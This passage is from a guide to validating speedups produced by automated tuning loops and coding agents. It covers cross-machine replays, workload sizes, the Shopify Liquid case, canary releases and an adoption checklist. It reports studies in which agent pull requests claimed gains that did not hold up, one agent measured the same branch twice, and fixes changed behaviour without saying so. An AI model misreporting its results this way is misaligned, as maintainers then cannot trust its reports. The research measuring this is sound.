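Six pairs are too few to confirm a gain of 1 second. The reviewer can instead remove several small changes together and see whether the program slows down. If it doesn't, the reviewer can drop the complicated ones and keep those that simplify the code.

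Finally, the reviewer removes the remaining changes from the 55-second version one at a time, because an early change may have improved its parent version but become useless after later edits. Changes that depend on each other, such as a new data layout and the calculation that relies on it, have to be removed together.

Two changes can also make each other appear useless. If two caches store the same results, removing either one causes no slowdown, but removing both brings back the original delay. The reviewer should therefore remove one apparently useless change, then test the others again before removing the next.

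## Checking a gain elsewhere before adopting it

After the audit, a team knows that the kept changes make the program faster on the loop's own machine and inputs. Users run the program on other machines and inputs, often with far more data, and the gain may shrink or turn into a slowdown. Before adopting the changes, the team should test them under those conditions, review the code, release it to a few users first and keep a quick way to return to the old version.

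### Other machines

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the speedups from known optimizations hold up on different processors. The study used 740 tasks from three benchmarks in which agents try to speed up real software projects. Each task has a reference patch, a known optimization that the agent tries to match. Chen and colleagues ran every reference patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, two with Intel processors and two with AMD, released between 2019 and 2025. This gave 12 runs per patch.

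| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the old code in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in run time | Median variation between replays (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% | 3.81 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.41 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% | 2.41 points |

Each benchmark has its own rule for including a task. GSO requires most tests to run at least 1.2 times as fast, SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%, and SWE-fficiency requires a gain larger than twice the standard deviation of the new run times.

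SWE-Perf did worst, even though its timings varied the least, because its effects are tiny. A variation of 1.4 points hardly matters for a patch that halves the run time, but it can easily turn a saving of 0.03% into a slowdown. Of the 138 SWE-Perf patches that ran on every machine, 101 had a median effect within 5 points of zero. The typical effect may be somewhat larger than 0.03%, because the benchmark reports a cautious figure that accounts for statistical significance. Chen and colleagues suspect the effects are small because SWE-Perf times a project's existing unit tests, which may barely run the improved code. The other two benchmarks use workloads designed to measure performance.

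The GSO result is better than it looks. Most of its patches were always faster than the old code, but 52 of them fell below the required speedup at least once. A patch can fail because a single test runs 1.25 times as fast on one processor but only 1.15 times as fast on another. Passing all 12 replays is also hard. A patch with an independent 95% chance of passing each one would pass all 12 only 54% of the time.

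Budanaz and colleagues got more encouraging results when they moved loop kernels tuned by agents to a second machine. The agents had tuned the kernels on an AMD chip that combines a CPU and a GPU, while the second machine had an Nvidia GPU and a 72-core processor of a different design. The kernels included CPU code in C and Fortran, and GPU code in HIP (AMD's programming platform) and Triton (a language that works on several makers' GPUs).

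| Language | Skipped as device-specific | Correct among the rest | Correct as a share of all answers | Rank correlation of speedups | Average speedup compared with the first machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 29% | 99% | 70% | 0.96 | 1.61× |
| Fortran | 0% | 93% | 93% | 0.92 | 1.40× |
| HIP | 25% | 95% | 71% | 0.84 | 1.16× |
| Triton | 4% | 98% | 94% | 0.95 | 1.09× |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the kernels kept the same order, from the smallest speedup to the largest. The higher average speedups on the second machine don't mean that the agents' code suits it better. Each speedup compares the code with a baseline timed on the same machine, and in C the baseline made poorer use of the 72 cores than the agents' code did.

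The fourth column, calculated from the previous two, is more useful to someone who has to move code to another machine. About 30% of the C answers either contained instructions specific to one processor family or failed the correctness check on the new machine. The 7% of Fortran answers that failed may be a bigger concern, because nothing in their code showed that they were device-specific.

The two studies agree more than their headline figures suggest, since large gains mostly survived a change of processor in both. Chen and colleagues also set a harder test, because they required a patch to clear a threshold 12 times, whereas a rank correlation can stay high even if every small gain disappears. The late changes in a tuning loop often save only 1 or 2% each, so SWE-Perf is probably the better guide to whether those savings will carry over to another processor.

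A team can start by timing the original program and the final version on the oldest and newest machines its users have. If the total gain is similar on both, there's little need to test every change on every machine. If the gain falls well short on one machine, the team can remove half of the changes there, see whether the result improves, and keep narrowing the search. A hardware-specific change is fine for a service that runs on a single type of server, as long as the team keeps a general version for when it replaces the servers.

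### Other workloads and larger jobs

A change can also help at one workload size and hurt at another. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents had submitted to 582 open-source projects as pull requests, which ask maintainers to merge a change into a project's code. They rebuilt 30 of the merged fixes and timed the old and new code at three workload sizes. At each size, they ran each version in 12 separate processes, alternating between the two.

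Eight of the 30 fixes were slower than the old code at one of the workload sizes. Eighteen delivered the promised gain at the largest size, but five of those helped only with larger workloads. One fix, to a Java library, replaced a simple scan through a map's keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search. With the four keys in the fix's own test, the new code was 9% slower. With 600 keys, it was 4.8 times as fast. A program with thousands of tiny maps would run slower with this change, so it may be best to use the scan for small maps and the binary search for large ones.

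The sizes to test should come from real use. A team can record how large its users' inputs are and time the program on a small, a typical and a very large one. If the change speeds up some sizes and slows others, the team can weight the results by how often each size occurs to see whether users gain overall. A serious slowdown on common small inputs may still be a reason to reject the change.

For training scripts, the main question is whether a gain on a small model carries over to a large one. The 20 improvements from Karpathy's two-day run carried over as a set, cutting the larger model's time to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is weaker evidence about each change, because some may have done nothing at the larger size. When a large run is expensive, it still makes sense to test the whole set first. A few more runs with groups of changes removed can then show which ones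 matter.

### Shopify's Liquid

Lütke's work on Liquid shows that a good benchmark result can be far from adoption. Willison (2026) reports that about 120 automated experiments in *Shopify/liquid* led to 93 commits, with a 53% gain on the benchmark and 61% fewer memory allocations. This was impressive for a 20-year-old codebase that hundreds of people had already worked on.

Most of the changes were small. One replaced a pattern-matching search in the tokenizer, the part that splits a template into pieces, with a search for single bytes. It reduced parsing time by about 12%. Another stored the text of every whole number from 0 to 999 so that the program didn't have to create it again, which avoided 267 allocations per render. A shop whose templates mostly print larger numbers would gain little from this second change. Lütke may have had this kind of change in mind when he suspected some overfitting.

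Liquid's unit tests checked that the code still behaved correctly, but not whether other people's templates would run faster. Some programmers also doubted that the code should be merged. A Hacker News commenter who had worked on optimizers warned that "not every 50% speedup is a good idea to pursue".

Lütke opened the pull request in March 2026, and it apparently remained unmerged in early April, when two other people proposed alternatives. jg-rp (2026), in *Another template tokenizer implementation*, timed three tokenizers on a Mac Mini:

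| Tokenizer | Time per run |
|---|---|
| Liquid 5.12.0 | 376 µs |
| Lütke's pull request | 219 µs |
| jg-rp's version | 196 µs |

This part of the gain held up when somebody else measured it, at 42% less time than the released version. But these timings used YJIT, an optional compiler that speeds up Ruby programs while they run. With YJIT off, Lütke's tokenizer did not beat the simpler method from the older Liquid 5.6.0, although jg-rp's did.

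The other proposal, cpakman's *Performance* (2026), changed only five files. It cut combined parsing and rendering time by 11% and allocations by 15% compared with Liquid's main version. It replaced some of the same kind of scanning code as Lütke's pull request, which suggests the main version still contained that code.

A project may benefit more from an 11% gain that changes only five files than from a 53% gain that nobody merges. A team with a long branch of kept changes can submit them in small groups, starting with those that save the most time per line of new code. Each group needs to be measured against the current main version, because part of its original gain may have depended on changes that haven't been merged yet.

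### What people measure before merging

*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 that showed no sign of AI involvement. All were opened between December 2024 and June 2026.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Offered evidence for the speedup | 82.3% | 80.6% |
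| Main evidence was a benchmark (where offered) | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Main evidence was reasoning about the code (where offered) | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Evidence included a performance figure (where offered) | 50.9% | 52.4% |

Only about 42% of the pull requests in each group gave a performance figure (the second row multiplied by the last). The gap in benchmark use had closed by the second quarter of 2026, when agents relied on benchmarks in 60.1% of cases and people in 58.7%.

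Both groups also tended to leave out drawbacks. Of 96 pull requests with a reported speed benefit from caching or buffering, which usually use more memory to gain speed, only 29 included a memory figure and only 17 included a report of higher memory use. Peng and colleagues counted the claims in the pull requests without running the code, so some of the benchmarks may have been poor or even invented.

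Qi and colleagues ran some of the code and found that many of the claimed gains did not hold up. Of the 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the claimed gain, three made the program faster but by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. They also re-ran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. Six of those claims held up, four held up in part, and 13 did not. In one of the failures, the agent had profiled the same branch for both the before and after measurements.

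These figures can't show whether maintainers merge the better fixes, because Qi and colleagues selected and measured the two groups differently. The merged fixes were all easy to rebuild, and were measured much more carefully than the rejected fixes, which got only three runs per version. Small, self-contained fixes are easier to rebuild and may also be more likely to bring no gain, so the true failure rate among merged fixes could be lower. The fixes date from October 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may do better.

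There is little sign that maintainers checked the speedups, though. They merged half of the accepted fixes within about 1.2 hours. They asked for a measurement in only 3% of rejections and gave no reason in 61%. How often a project had merged earlier agent pull requests predicted the outcome far better than the evidence did. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%.

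People's own work often gets no closer check. Qi and colleagues looked at pull requests of all kinds in five projects, where maintainers had merged 80% of those by people and 41% of those by agents. When someone other than the author had approved a pull request, the merge rate was about 95% for both groups. But 61% of the human pull requests without such approval were also merged, usually by their authors.

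Neither study re-ran performance fixes by people. SWE-Perf's reference patches offer a rough comparison, since they come from real pull requests to Python projects and presumably people wrote most of them. In the replay by Chen and colleagues, 92 of those 140 patches failed to beat the old code at least once. Agents seem to have picked up developers' old habit of measuring poorly before merging. A tuning loop can do better than either group because it already has a harness and a log to draw on when filling in the pull request.

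### Reviewing what the new code does

Checking for speed alone would have missed the worst problems in the merged fixes. Qi and colleagues generated tests aimed at every changed line and ran them on both the old and new code. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. Ten of these differences were intended or harmless, but the other 14 fixes changed behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of those 14, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs it was supposed to handle.

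The new binary search in the Java library could miss a key if the keys had been added in descending order. A faster covariance function had errors of up to 13% on numbers far from zero. A rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active, a fault that would never appear in a test with ten clients.

A tuning loop can use the same method before adoption by running the original and final programs on thousands of generated and recorded inputs and comparing every output. The generated inputs should include empty, very large, unsorted and invalid ones. Someone then has to review each kind of difference, because some, such as a changed error message or a different order of results, may be acceptable.

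The tests that came with the fixes were little help. In 17 of the 28 cases where they could run on the old code, they passed there too, so they couldn't have shown that the fix improved anything. One test required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the old version took only about 0.04 milliseconds. A useful performance test fails on the old code and passes on the new. Fixed time limits are also unreliable when test machines differ in speed, so it's safer to keep a copy of the old function, time both versions in the same run and require, say, that the new one be at least 1.3 times as fast.

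A reviewer should also be able to explain why each change helps and decide whether the team would still want the code if the gain were half as large. In the study, deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes, compared with 15% in rejected fixes. This fits Karpathy's advice to favor simplifications, though it doesn't prove that maintainers merged the fixes because they removed code.

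### Releasing gradually

Even careful tests leave out some of what happens in real use. A gradual release, often called a canary release, limits the damage from problems the tests missed by giving the new version to a small share of users or servers first. The team watches errors, speed and memory, then raises the share in steps, perhaps from 1% to 10%, 50% and 100%.

Small gains are harder to confirm this way than the huge number of requests suggests. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, with an average response time of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 150. If 5% of requests go to the new version, the standard error of the difference after one day is

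150 × √(1/500,000 + 1/9,500,000) = 0.22 milliseconds

A gain of 1%, or 2 milliseconds, would then look unmistakable, but it could come from differences between servers. If those requests all go to four servers, and identical servers typically differ in speed by 2%, the average of the four is uncertain by 2% ÷ √4 = 1%. A version that is 1% slower would look faster about 16% of the time. Detecting a 1% gain with the 80% power used earlier takes about 25 servers with the new version. Swapping the versions between two groups of servers halfway through takes fewer, because it cancels out the permanent differences between the groups. A newly started version should also have time to fill its caches before anyone compares it with the old one.

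Confirming a gain as small as the 0.7% that AlphaEvolve achieved in Google's data centers takes a very large number of machines. Most teams have too few, so for them the canary release is mainly a check for harm, and careful paired timings remain the best evidence of a small gain.

The release should also track the real goal, which the loop may never have measured. For example, the similarity score in Amazon's book-clustering system doesn't measure whether shoppers find the clusters useful.

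Rolling back has to be fast, so it's best to put a large change behind a setting that switches between the old and new code without a new release. Rolling back becomes difficult once the new version has saved data in a format the old one can't read. To avoid this, a team can first release a version that reads both formats but still writes the old one, and start writing the new format only when every server can read it. A Latent Space interview with Shopify's technology chief lists rollbacks, failing tests and the number of pull requests among the new bottlenecks as agents write more code. It also argues for spending more on reviewing code than on generating it.

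### A checklist for adoption

1. **Fix the version.** Stop the loop and record the exact code, settings and library versions under test. A later edit needs new measurements.
2. **Write down what would count as success.** For example, require a gain of at least 5% on the main type of machine, no slowdown over 2% on any other, and no more than 10% extra memory.
3. **Test other machines and settings.** Time both versions on each one, and include optional compilers and different numbers of processor cores if users can choose them.
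4. **Test small, typical and very large inputs.** Use recorded inputs that the loop has never seen.
5. **Compare outputs.** Run both versions on generated and recorded inputs, and explain every kind of difference.
6. **Split the branch for review.** Submit related changes together and keep unrelated ones apart. Give each group its measured gain, the uncertainty, the number of attempts behind it and its costs.
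7. **Add a performance test that fails on the old code.** Otherwise a later edit could undo the gain without anyone noticing.
8. **Try the rollback before the release.** Include any saved data in the trial.
9. **Release in steps.** Set the limits on errors, slow requests and memory beforehand, and give one person the authority to stop.
10. **Test old gains again.** Repeat the measurements after a change of processor, compiler or major library, or when typical inputs grow. A handwritten routine that once beat a library may be slower than the library's next version. Delete any old optimization that no longer helps.
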